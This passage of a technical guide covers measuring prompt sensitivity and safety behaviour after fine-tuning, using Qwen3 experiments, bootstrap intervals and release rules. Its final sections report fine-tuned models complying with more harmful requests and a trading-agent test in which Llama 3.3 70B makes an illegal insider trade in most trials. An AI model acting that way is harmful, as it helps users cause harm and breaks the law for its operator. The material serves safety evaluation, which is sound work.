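The POSIX test used variants of 5,000 prompts from Alpaca-Cleaned, which was also one of the training datasets, so a third of the combinations were tested on versions of prompts the model may have trained on. This overlap can't explain the whole result for Llama 3 8B, which also became more sensitive after training on the other two datasets. A team that does its own instruction tuning could try different loss weights as well as varying the training prompts.

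### Released pairs under POSIX

The 2024 POSIX paper tested four released pairs on MMLU and on open-ended requests from Alpaca. Each cell gives the index for the pretrained-only model, then for the instruction-tuned one:

| Pair | Templates, MMLU | Paraphrases, MMLU | Templates, Alpaca | Paraphrases, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
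| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The instruction-tuned models were mostly less sensitive than their pretrained versions to changes in the prompt template (the layout of the prompt, such as the labels and separators around a question) and more sensitive to paraphrases. For Llama 3 8B, paraphrasing an open-ended request changed the probability of a response by an average factor of about 1.3 per token before instruction tuning and 1.5 after.

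The data used for instruction tuning also affects robustness. Chatterjee and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on FLAN alone, a collection with many multiple-choice questions and prompt templates. The model's template sensitivity on MMLU fell to 0.23, far below both released versions, while its paraphrase sensitivity stayed at 0.16. Knowing that a model is instruction-tuned is therefore not enough to predict which perturbations it will handle well.

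### What a fair comparison requires

Both models need the same number of worked examples in the prompt, and it's worth testing more than one number because the ranking can change. Without examples, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was slightly less sensitive to paraphrases on MMLU than the pretrained version (0.135 against 0.160). With one example, both became less sensitive, but the chat version was now the more sensitive of the two (0.064 against 0.035).

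*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in accuracy. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the pretrained-only Qwen3 14B scored 97.7% without examples in the prompt, while the instruction-tuned version scored 67.0%. With eight examples, the pretrained-only version scored 96.2% and the instruction-tuned version 97.4%.

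The way the study ran the models probably explains much of the first gap. Each model had 20 attempts at each question and got credit if any was right. The pretrained-only model's attempts began with different tokens, whereas the instruction-tuned model sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes most attempts nearly identical. A helper model extracted the pretrained-only model's answers from free text, while the instruction-tuned model had to write its answers in JSON. Grading rules also affected the scores. On a harder mathematics test, the pretrained-only Qwen3 14B led by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another.

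Strict output formats can disadvantage pretrained-only models. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a pretrained-only Qwen3 8B failed to produce valid structured output in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for two instruction-tuned models from other families. A tester should count these formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

The scoring protocol can affect whether instruction tuning appears to have any effect. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models on ten multiple-choice datasets. They asked each model to choose an answer, and they also turned every option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability per token. Instruction tuning clearly raised accuracy on the questions but barely changed it on the statements. When they compared the probabilities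 of the options within the original question, they got results similar to those from asking directly, so two probability-based protocols can disagree.

The chat template, the markers and layout that separate the user's message from the reply in an instruction-tuned model's training, is harder to match because a pretrained-only model normally has none. Leaving the template out, as *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends, gives both models identical input, but people normally use the instruction-tuned model with it. The template can have a large effect. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding it lowered accuracy on mathematics questions for all six models tested. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found that it greatly increased the probability margins of two Qwen2.5 Instruct models but left every instruction-tuned model ahead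 of its pretrained version. A template could therefore change a POSIX score, which depends on the size of such differences, without changing which answers the model chooses.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compromises by keeping the template for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but matching the wording inside it to the plain prompt given to the pretrained-only model. For a perturbation test, the most informative design is to run the instruction-tuned model on the same altered questions with and without its template. The run without the template shows how the two models differ on identical input, and the run with it shows how the tuned model will behave in use.

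## Qwen3 before and after supervised fine-tuning

A team that fine-tunes a model itself knows exactly what changed and can test the result against the starting model. Choi compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Choi started from released models that were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how narrow SFT affects a model that can already follow instructions.

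### The training and the test

The models learned to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi took 5,000 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Each query came with one passage marked as relevant and one returned by a keyword search, which Choi labelled irrelevant. MS MARCO often marks only one relevant passage per query (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track*). Some of the passages Choi labelled irrelevant may therefore have been good answers.

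Each training run used a single instruction for all 10,000 examples. Under instruction A, the model judges whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B adds a long definition under which a passage counts only if it answers the query directly and substantially. Instruction C is a shorter version of that rule. The examples, their labels and the LoRA settings were the same for every instruction. Choi trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which changed the initial values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples.

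For the test, GPT-5.5 drafted new wordings of the instruction. Choi screened them by hand and chose ten before testing any model. None of the ten exactly matches a training instruction, but both examples in the paper use instruction A's criterion, whether the passage "answers the query". The test may therefore have been easier for models trained with A than for those trained with B.

The test set has 43 queries from TREC 2019, an evaluation in which human assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). A keyword search retrieved 100 passages for each query, and the model reordered them by the log probability of "Relevant" minus that of "Irrelevant".

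The score for each query is nDCG@10, which rewards a model for putting the best passages near the top of the first ten. If *gᵢ* is the grade of the passage in position *i*, then in the simplest version

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{DCG@10 of the best possible order}}.$$

Suppose a query has two useful passages, with grades 3 and 2. A model that ranks them first and third scores 3/1 + 2/2 = 4. The best order ranks them first and second and scores 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the model's nDCG@10 is 4/4.26 = 0.94. If the model swapped the two passages, its nDCG@10 would be 0.82.

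Let *Mₖ* be the average nDCG@10 over the 43 queries under wording *k*. Instruction sensitivity, *S*, is the sample standard deviation of the ten values of *Mₖ*. For a training instruction *T*, the change after SFT is

$$\Delta S_T = S_{\text{after},T}-S_{\text{before}},$$

and the contrast between two training instructions is

$$D(A,B)=\Delta S_B-\Delta S_A=S_{\text{after},B}-S_{\text{after},A}.$$

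A positive *D* means that training with B left the model more sensitive to wording than training with A did. Choi calculates *S* separately for each of the three tuned models and then averages the results. Averaging the scores first would cancel some of the variation between wordings and make the models look steadier than they are.

### The results by model size

| Model | *S* before | *S* after A | *S* after B | Change with A (95% interval) | Change with B (95% interval) |
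|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | −0.0640 (−0.0846 to −0.0418) | −0.0607 (−0.0781 to −0.0407) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | −0.0189 (−0.0339 to −0.0072) | −0.0180 (−0.0322 to −0.0051) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | −0.0039 (−0.0151 to +0.0032) | +0.0063 (−0.0073 to +0.0166) |

Fine-tuning clearly reduced sensitivity in the two smaller models. Before tuning, the 1.7B model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. Fine-tuning also raised both models' scores under all ten wordings, whichever instruction Choi trained with, so the smaller spread did not come from lower scores on the better wordings. One plausible reason for the improvement is that the examples taught the models the task, so they relied less on the instruction, though Choi's experiment does not test this.

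*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, drawing random numbers from a stated distribution. It covers 12 models fine-tuned on a single prompt template and then tested on four versions of the prompt. Every fine-tuned model's scores varied less across the versions than its starting model's, and its worst score was better than the starting model's best.

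Before fine-tuning, the 8B Qwen3 model was much less sensitive than the smaller models. Its *S* fell by 31% with instruction A and rose by 50% with instruction B, but both intervals include zero. The contrast between the two instructions is clearer, with *D* = 0.0103 and an interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173. Instruction C gave almost the same contrast with A (0.0106, from 0.0025 to 0.0173). For the smaller models, the contrasts between A and B were 0.0034 and 0.0009, and both intervals include zero.

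Choi also tried instructions A and B on two models from other families. In Gemma 2 9B, *S* fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with A and to 0.0083 with B. The contrast of 0.0024 has the same sign as in Qwen3 8B, but its interval includes zero (−0.0013 to 0.0086). In Mistral 7B, *S* fell from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with A and to 0.0155 with B, a contrast of −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027). Neither model became more sensitive with B, so the rise in Qwen3 8B is not a general effect of strict instructions on models of this size.

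A team choosing what to deploy also needs the mean and lowest scores:

| Model | Mean before | Mean after A | Mean after B | Lowest before | Lowest after A | Lowest after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 | 0.2003 | 0.4801 | 0.4547 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 | 0.5684 | 0.6991 | 0.6851 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 | 0.6887 | 0.7268 | 0.6900 |

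The 4B model trained with A scored slightly higher than the untuned 8B model on both its mean and its lowest score. Its lowest score was also higher than that of the 8B model trained with B, although its mean was 0.005 lower. A team with this task could reasonably fine-tune the smaller model and save on running costs.

### How the paired bootstrap works

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much the results would vary if the test had used other queries of the same kind. It reuses scores that the team already has, so no model has to run again. For the 8B comparison it works like this:

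1. Collect the nDCG@10 of each of the 43 queries under each of the ten wordings, for the starting model, the three models trained with A and the three trained with B. That makes 43 × 10 × 7 = 3,010 scores.
2. Draw 43 queries at random from the 43, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some queries come up two or three times, and on average about 16 don't come up at all.
3. Average the scores over this list of queries, using the same list for every model and every wording. Each model now has ten new scores.
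4. Calculate *S* for each model, average it over the three seeds, and subtract to get the change in *S* and the contrast *D*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 results. The range that remains after dropping the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% is the 95% interval.

Using the same queries for both models matters because some queries are hard for every model. If the starting model drew mostly easy queries and the tuned model drew mostly hard ones, the gap between them would largely reflect the draw. The variance of a difference is

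$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Suppose two models' average scores each have a standard error of 0.03, and the averages have a correlation of 0.9 because the models tend to score low on the same queries. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of 0.013. If each model were tested on a separate draw of queries, the averages would be uncorrelated and the standard error would be 0.042, more than twice the 0.02 gain in the 8B model's mean.

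Using the same queries for every wording is just as important. If each wording's score had an independent error of 0.03, *S* would be about 0.03 even for a model unaffected by wording, which is higher than any value of *S* for the 8B model. Using the same queries removes most of this noise, but part of any measured *S* is still due to chance.

The pairing also explains why the contrast can be clear when neither change is. Both changes subtract the starting model's *S*, which is uncertain, but it cancels out in the contrast, leaving only the difference between the tuned models. For A and B, *D* was positive in 99.6% of the resampled tests. The result for instruction C adds less support than it seems to, because both contrasts use the same three models trained with A. If those models happened to be unusually steady, both contrasts would be too large.

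Forty-three queries is also a small sample for this method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated paired comparisons of models on small test sets and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals it tried contained the true difference much less often than they should have. Those simulations used right-or-wrong answers, so they don't show how far off Choi's intervals are, but accurate intervals could well be wider.

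### What three seeds cannot show

The bootstrap resamples the queries but always uses the same training runs. Its intervals therefore describe how these particular models would do on other queries, and they don't allow for how much a fourth or fifth training run might differ. Knopov and Shvai (2026) separate the two sources of variation in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. If *n* is the number of runs per training method, σ² the variance between runs and *v* the variance due to the test items, then with a fresh test sample for every run

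$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{difference between methods}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2+v_A}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2+v_B}{n_B}.$$

A larger test set reduces *v* but leaves σ² as it was. Only more training runs reduce the part due to σ².

Ignoring the variation between runs can change a conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on household records, found an effect of 0.0037. Averaging over five seeds gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well gave an interval from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the study reported no effect. In *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), a study on models that estimate where a person is looking, two analyses of the same comparison disagreed when they used three seeds but agreed when they used five.

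In Choi's experiment, the contrast between A and B for the 8B model was 0.0116, 0.0064 and 0.0128 in the three seeds. All three have the same sign, but this would happen one time in four if the two instructions were equivalent and each seed were equally likely to favour either. The sizes are stronger evidence, because a 95% *t* interval calculated from the three values runs from 0.0018 to 0.0187, which excludes zero. However, the interval assumes that the contrasts are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three values, and it treats the 43 queries as fixed. Choi accepts that three seeds are too few for strong conclusions about training runs in general.

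Other studies suggest how many runs such conclusions need. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA and found that changing the seed moved the scores more than any change to the data or the training recipe did. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Showing that two methods are equally good can also take many runs. Knopov and Shvai analysed an image-recognition case in which two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

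A team about to release one particular model can test it directly, so it doesn't need a dozen seeds. The number of seeds matters when the team wants to choose a training instruction for future use, or plans to retrain every month and rely on the first test's result.

### Alarm rules for the 8B model trained with instruction B

Suppose a team has trained Qwen3 8B with instruction B and must decide whether to replace the starting model with it. These are the scores under each wording, averaged over the three seeds:

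| Wording | Before | After A | After B | Change with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 0.7019 | 0.7268 | 0.6900 | −0.0119 |
| I2 | 0.6933 | 0.7295 | 0.7117 | +0.0184 |
| I3 | 0.7211 | 0.7407 | 0.7151 | −0.0060 |
| I4 | 0.6887 | 0.7457 | 0.7426 | +0.0539 |
| I5 | 0.7174 | 0.7439 | 0.7459 | +0.0285 |
| I6 | 0.7138 | 0.7511 | 0.7410 | +0.0272 |
| I7 | 0.7031 | 0.7373 | 0.7292 | +0.0261 |
| I8 | 0.7190 | 0.7475 | 0.7450 | +0.0260 |
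| I9 | 0.7107 | 0.7338 | 0.7296 | +0.0189 |
| I10 | 0.7274 | 0.7484 | 0.7434 | +0.0160 |

Six simple rules give conflicting results. The thresholds of 25% and 0.005 are only illustrations.

| The alarm goes off if | Result | Alarm? | Is that the right response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean score falls | 0.7096 to 0.7293 | No | Yes, but the rule misses losses on single wordings |
| Any wording's score falls | I1 and I3 fall | Yes | As a reason to look closer, not to block the release |
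| *S* rises by more than 25% | Up 50% | Yes | Only as a reason to look closer |
| The interval for the change in *S* is entirely above zero | −0.0073 to +0.0166 | No | Yes, but silence doesn't show that the model is safe to release |
| The lowest score falls | 0.6887 to 0.6900 | No | No, because at least one of the three runs did worse |
| The interval for the change in *S* extends above 0.005 | Upper end is 0.0166 | Yes | Yes, if steadiness across wordings is a requirement |

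Almost all of the 50% rise in *S* after training with B comes from one wording, I1, which is the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?" with a request for a one-word label. Calculated from the averaged scores in the table, the trained model's *S* is 0.0185 with I1 and 0.0131 without it. The starting model's *S* without I1 is 0.0130. The rise is therefore hardly relevant to an application that will use its own longer prompt and never the bare question.

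The lowest score doesn't show that tuning moved scores in both directions. The score on I4, the weakest wording before tuning, rose by 0.054, while the score on I1, the weakest afterward, fell by 0.012. The average over seeds also doesn't show how much the runs differ. The three runs' scores on I1 have a mean of 0.6900 and a standard deviation of 0.0202, so at least one must be about 0.678 or lower, which is below the starting model's lowest score on any wording. A team would deploy one of these runs, not their average, so it should apply the rule to the run it plans to release.

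A rule triggered by a drop on any wording gets stricter as wordings are added, as other all-or-nothing measures do, because each score may drop by chance. The drop on I1 is about the size of its standard error over the three seeds (0.0202/√3 = 0.0117). The drop on I3 is half as large, though results on I3 varied less between runs. Choi gives no intervals for single wordings, but a team with per-query scores could calculate them using the same bootstrap.

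Tools that automate such checks often use fixed thresholds. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing new versions of text classifiers, raises an alarm when a measured change crosses a preset limit. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, it reported 16 regressions and flagged 11 of them as reasons to block a release. A fixed limit is simple to apply, but chance largely determines whether a result near the limit passes.

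*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules for deciding whether to release a model. A team can release it if the measured loss is within a tolerance, if a test fails to detect a loss beyond the tolerance, or if a non-inferiority test shows with enough confidence that the loss is within the tolerance. In one example, the true loss is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A team using the second rule would release this bad model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for a team using the non-inferiority test.

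Noise makes harm harder to detect, so a model can pass the detection rule more easily when the test is poor. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the rule even more lenient. In simulations with 32 groups of test questions, where the model's performance on one group had fallen slightly more than the tolerance allowed, the detection rule allowed release in 99.7% of trials. A rule based only on the measured drop allowed release in about 41%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

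With a tolerance of 0.005 on *S*, Choi's 8B model trained with A passes all three rules, because even the upper end of its interval is 0.0032. The 8B model trained with B passes the detection rule because its interval includes zero, but it fails on the measured change (0.0063) and on the non-inferiority test. Saying that B caused no significant increase in sensitivity would be accurate, but it would be a poor reason to release the model, because the interval is consistent with *S* having more than doubled, from 0.0126 to 0.0292.

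For a real check, the team would set the tolerance before the test and apply the same method to the score under each wording. If it requires every wording to pass, it doesn't need a stricter significance level for each, though a good model becomes less likely to pass as the number of wordings grows. Non-inferiority tests can also reject too many new models. When Zhang and colleagues tried theirs on a small digit-recognition dataset, they kept the old model in every run because there was too little data, and 43 queries may also be too few.

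In this case, the team can more easily switch to A, since training with A takes no more resources than training with B. The model trained with A scored higher than the starting model under all ten wordings, and higher than the model trained with B under nine of them. If the team switches to A because of these results, it should confirm the choice on new queries. Zhang and colleagues simulated searches through 100 harmful candidates using one set of test data, and at least one candidate passed in 97.5% of trials when there was no correction for the search. Training on several wordings at once is another option, covered later. Safety behaviour after tuning needs separate tests.

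### Product search: one model, two scoring protocols

Choi's second task was to decide whether a product matches a shopping query, using English data from Amazon. The model was again Qwen3 8B, and Choi scored its answers in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote up to six tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and a program checked whether the reply began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In forced choice, the program compared the probabilities of the two complete labels and picked the more probable one. Choi trained the model on one of two instructions, E1 or E10, and tested it on ten wordings that included both.

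| | *S* before | *S* after training on E1 | *S* after training on E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning seems to make the model more sensitive to wording under free generation, but the increase nearly disappears under forced choice. Average accuracy rose from about 66% to 67% under both protocols. Formatting failures can't explain the difference between protocols, because 99.8% of the generated replies began with a valid label. The protocols probably gave different answers mainly when labels were almost equally likely, since free generation picks the most probable first token while forced choice compares whole labels.

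The differences are small, however, and Choi gives no intervals for them. The starting model's accuracies are all multiples of 1/600, so the test set probably had 600 items. Before tuning, the two protocols never differed by more than half a percentage point on any wording, which would be a net difference of three items. Gaps this small are enough to move *S* from 0.0121 to 0.0136, so a change of a few thousandths on such a test is weak evidence of a real difference.

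Some of the apparent rise also comes from including the training instructions in the test. Each tuned model did best on the wording it had trained on. The model trained on E1, for instance, scored 70.3% on E1 and 67.2% on average. On the other eight wordings, *S* under free generation, calculated from the averaged scores, fell from 0.0130 to 0.0068 after training on E1 and rose only to 0.0137 after training on E10. The protocols still give opposite results for the model trained on E10, whose *S* under forced choice fell from 0.0138 to 0.0097. A gain on the wording that the application will use is welcome, but it increases *S*, so a team should report scores on the training wording separately from scores on new wordings.

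### Prompt sensitivity caused by scoring

Scoring can have a far larger effect than this. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring rather than the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options. For two of the open-ended benchmarks, a program extracted the answer or measured its word overlap with the correct one. As an alternative, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's full reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

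On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The lowest score is what guessing would give, although the model can answer about 90% of the questions. The format of the templates may explain this. Some label the options with numbers instead of letters, and some call for a reply such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. If a scorer compares the probabilities of bare letters when the model was about to write a sentence, those probabilities are weak evidence of the model's answer.

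Careful grading rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, the program simplified each expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct answer. The models' rankings under different templates had an average correlation of 0.96, whether the program or a judge graded the answers.

The judge did not make all the rankings stable. Among the four open models, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA questions. With all seven models, the GPQA correlation is 0.90, probably because the three commercial models were well ahead of the others under any template. A buyer choosing among the open models for difficult questions would still have to test several prompts.

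Individual answers also kept changing. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their marks agreed well with the judge's overall, but less well on questions about stories. On 27% of the questions (48% on GPQA), at least one template led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer. Hua and colleagues take the marks as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. The averages support this, but they would not reassure a user who needs the same question to get the same verdict every time.

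Probability scoring exaggerated sensitivity in these tests, but in Choi's product search it made the tuned model look steadier. The direction of the effect can also differ between models on a single benchmark. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% when the scorer compared probabilities and 45.7% when the model wrote its answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. Neither protocol is a safer default, so a team should score both the starting and tuned models the way the application will use them. A search engine that sorts passages by probability needs probability scoring, as in Choi's first task. If the application instead reads a label from the model's reply, the team needs to test with free generation and read the replies with the same program the application will use.

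A team that uses a judge model has to keep the judge's prompt fixed as well. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but they didn't test rewordings of the judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested them and found that judges given very similar prompts sometimes agreed no more than they would by chance. If the judging prompt changed between the tests of the starting and tuned models, the team could mistake a change in the judge for an effect of fine-tuning.

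## Checking safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Choi's tests measured how well tuned models judged passages and products, but not whether the training had also made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can have that effect even if the training data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports two findings that a team should treat separately: fine-tuning made models comply with more harmful requests, and small changes in procedure changed the measured results.

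### Harmless training data, more harmful answers

The team, from Canada's National Research Council, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general collections of instructions and answers, in versions without safety-related questions. Each run used 14,624 examples from one collection and lasted five epochs (passes through the data). The team ran each pairing of model and collection with five random seeds and saved the model after each epoch, which gave 100 tuned models.

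They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. A judge model labels each reply by whether it substantially helps with the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of replies that do. This score rose substantially for both models on both datasets, and further training either kept it there or raised it more.

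To test whether the data's content was responsible, the team had Llama answer the same training questions and then trained it on its own answers. This produced another 50 tuned models, whose scores stayed much closer to the starting model's. Fraser and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from new content or formats in the data, and little from the fine-tuning process itself.

It is unclear how much safety training the models had before fine-tuning. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but the model pages it links to don't have "Instruct" in their names, the label Meta and Mistral give their instruction-tuned versions. If the models were only pretrained, some of the rise may reflect their learning to answer requests of any kind. That would also explain why training Llama on its own answers changed so little.

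The result also did not extend to GPT-4o mini, which the team tuned through OpenAI's service. After tuning, its harmfulness scores were lower than the starting model's. The service logged a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and the team suspects that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after tuning. A customer can't separate the effects of any such safeguards from those of the training data.

### How far the measurement moved

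Fraser and colleagues varied the training seed and the temperature, and ran the benchmark five times on some models. Scores generally varied more between runs for a tuned model than for its starting model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Even for Llama, the score ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one tuned model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

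Scores varied most between seeds for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of 9 points or about 40 requests. With 440 requests and an average score near 0.77, random sampling of the replies alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores would span less than 5 points on average. The training seed therefore probably contributed, though this was the widest gap and most were smaller.

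The verdict on a single prompt is less stable than the total across prompts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from one run matched the majority verdict from five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single run is one of the five.

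Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all variation. Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical replies in all five runs for only 154 of the 876 prompts, and for nine of those the judge's verdicts on the same text differed. In any case, a team should test at the temperature its users will get.

### Results on newer models

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They trained small instruction-tuned models for one epoch on 1,000 harmless examples modelled on Dolly, then tested them on SORRY-Bench at a temperature of 0.7. Averaged over three seeds, training in English raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma 3 1B fulfilled from 30.2% to 65.5%. Llama 3.2 1B rose only from 34.5% to 38.4%, and Qwen3 0.6B fell from 83.2% to 69.8%. Scores in the Canadian study were above 70%. Llama's small rise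 here fits the suspicion about that study's starting models, but the much shorter training could also explain the difference.

The language of the test also mattered. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed on English requests after training in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the starting model had, an increase that an English-only check would have missed.

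Some harmless datasets do far more damage than others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found sharp rises in harmful compliance in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models after only 100 harmless examples. In a follow-up by the Canadian group, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four instruction-tuned models on tasks with checkable answers. They tested each model on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of replies it called harmful, using the most accurate tuned model in each case:

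| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.39 | 5.11 | 27.01 | 6.80 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 11.23 | 6.93 | 8.46 | 7.03 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.76 | 3.62 | 14.15 | 5.71 |
| ARC, multiple choice | 10.65 | 6.51 | 48.74 | 35.76 |
| BoolQ, yes or no | 17.14 | 7.78 | 5.18 | 7.10 |

The percentage of replies classified as unsafe rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. The two largest rises are probably measurement errors. ARC training taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often replied to safety prompts the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter is harmless. Qwen3 4B's low percentage after BoolQ training is also doubtful, because that training led to incoherent replies too.

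The choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored well below its starting model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on another of the four prompt sets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of replies as well as their safety. Reading twenty replies would also have revealed the single-letter ones.

### Telling damage from noise

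One safety score before tuning and one after can't show whether a difference is damage or noise. Suppose a team gives 400 harmful requests to a starting model and two tuned models, P and Q, and runs the whole set five times on each. In this invented example, these are the numbers of harmful answers:

| | Starting model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 38 | 45 | 60 |
| Run 2 | 44 | 41 | 66 |
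| Run 3 | 41 | 48 | 63 |
| Run 4 | 47 | 43 | 58 |
| Run 5 | 40 | 48 | 68 |
| Mean | 42 | 45 | 63 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

A team that ran each model once might have got 38 for the starting model and 48 for P and concluded that P was clearly worse, or got 47 and 41 and concluded that P was safer. P's mean is only 3 higher than the starting model's, and its runs lie almost entirely within the starting model's range. The standard error of the difference is √(3.5²/5 + 3.1²/5), or about 2.1, and the 95% *t* interval is about −2 to 8 extra harmful answers. Q has become more harmful on these requests. Its lowest run is well above the starting model's highest, and its interval is about 15 to 27 extra harmful answers.

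P's result isn't enough to justify releasing it. If the team had decided beforehand to tolerate at most four extra harmful answers, P would fail a non-inferiority test, because its interval extends to eight. More runs would narrow the interval, but the team would still need the paired bootstrap to generalise to other requests, and more seeds to judge the training recipe.

The comparison only works if both models get the same prompts, system message, temperature, length limit and judge. If the team tests the starting model at temperature 0 and the tuned one at 0.7, the difference in their scores may come from the temperature. The starting model also needs as many repeated runs as the tuned one, because its published score doesn't show how much its results vary under the team's settings.

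### Reworded prompts as a control

Repeating the same prompts can't show whether a result depends on their wording. Aithos, a foundation that studies the reliability of AI decisions, tested this with a single scenario in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. The model acts as a trading agent for a struggling firm, receives inside information about a merger, and can trade on it illegally. Aithos wrote 36 formulations of the scenario and ran each 300 times on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

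The GPT and Claude models never made the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 70B's rate varied by 88.7 percentage points across the formulations. It made the trade in 77.3% of trials when the firm was called WhiteStone Inc and in 53.0% when it was called Granite Capital. With 300 trials, each rate has a standard error under 3 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A team that tested with WhiteStone Inc before fine-tuning and Granite Capital afterwards could report a 24-point improvement even if fine-tuning had no effect on this behaviour.

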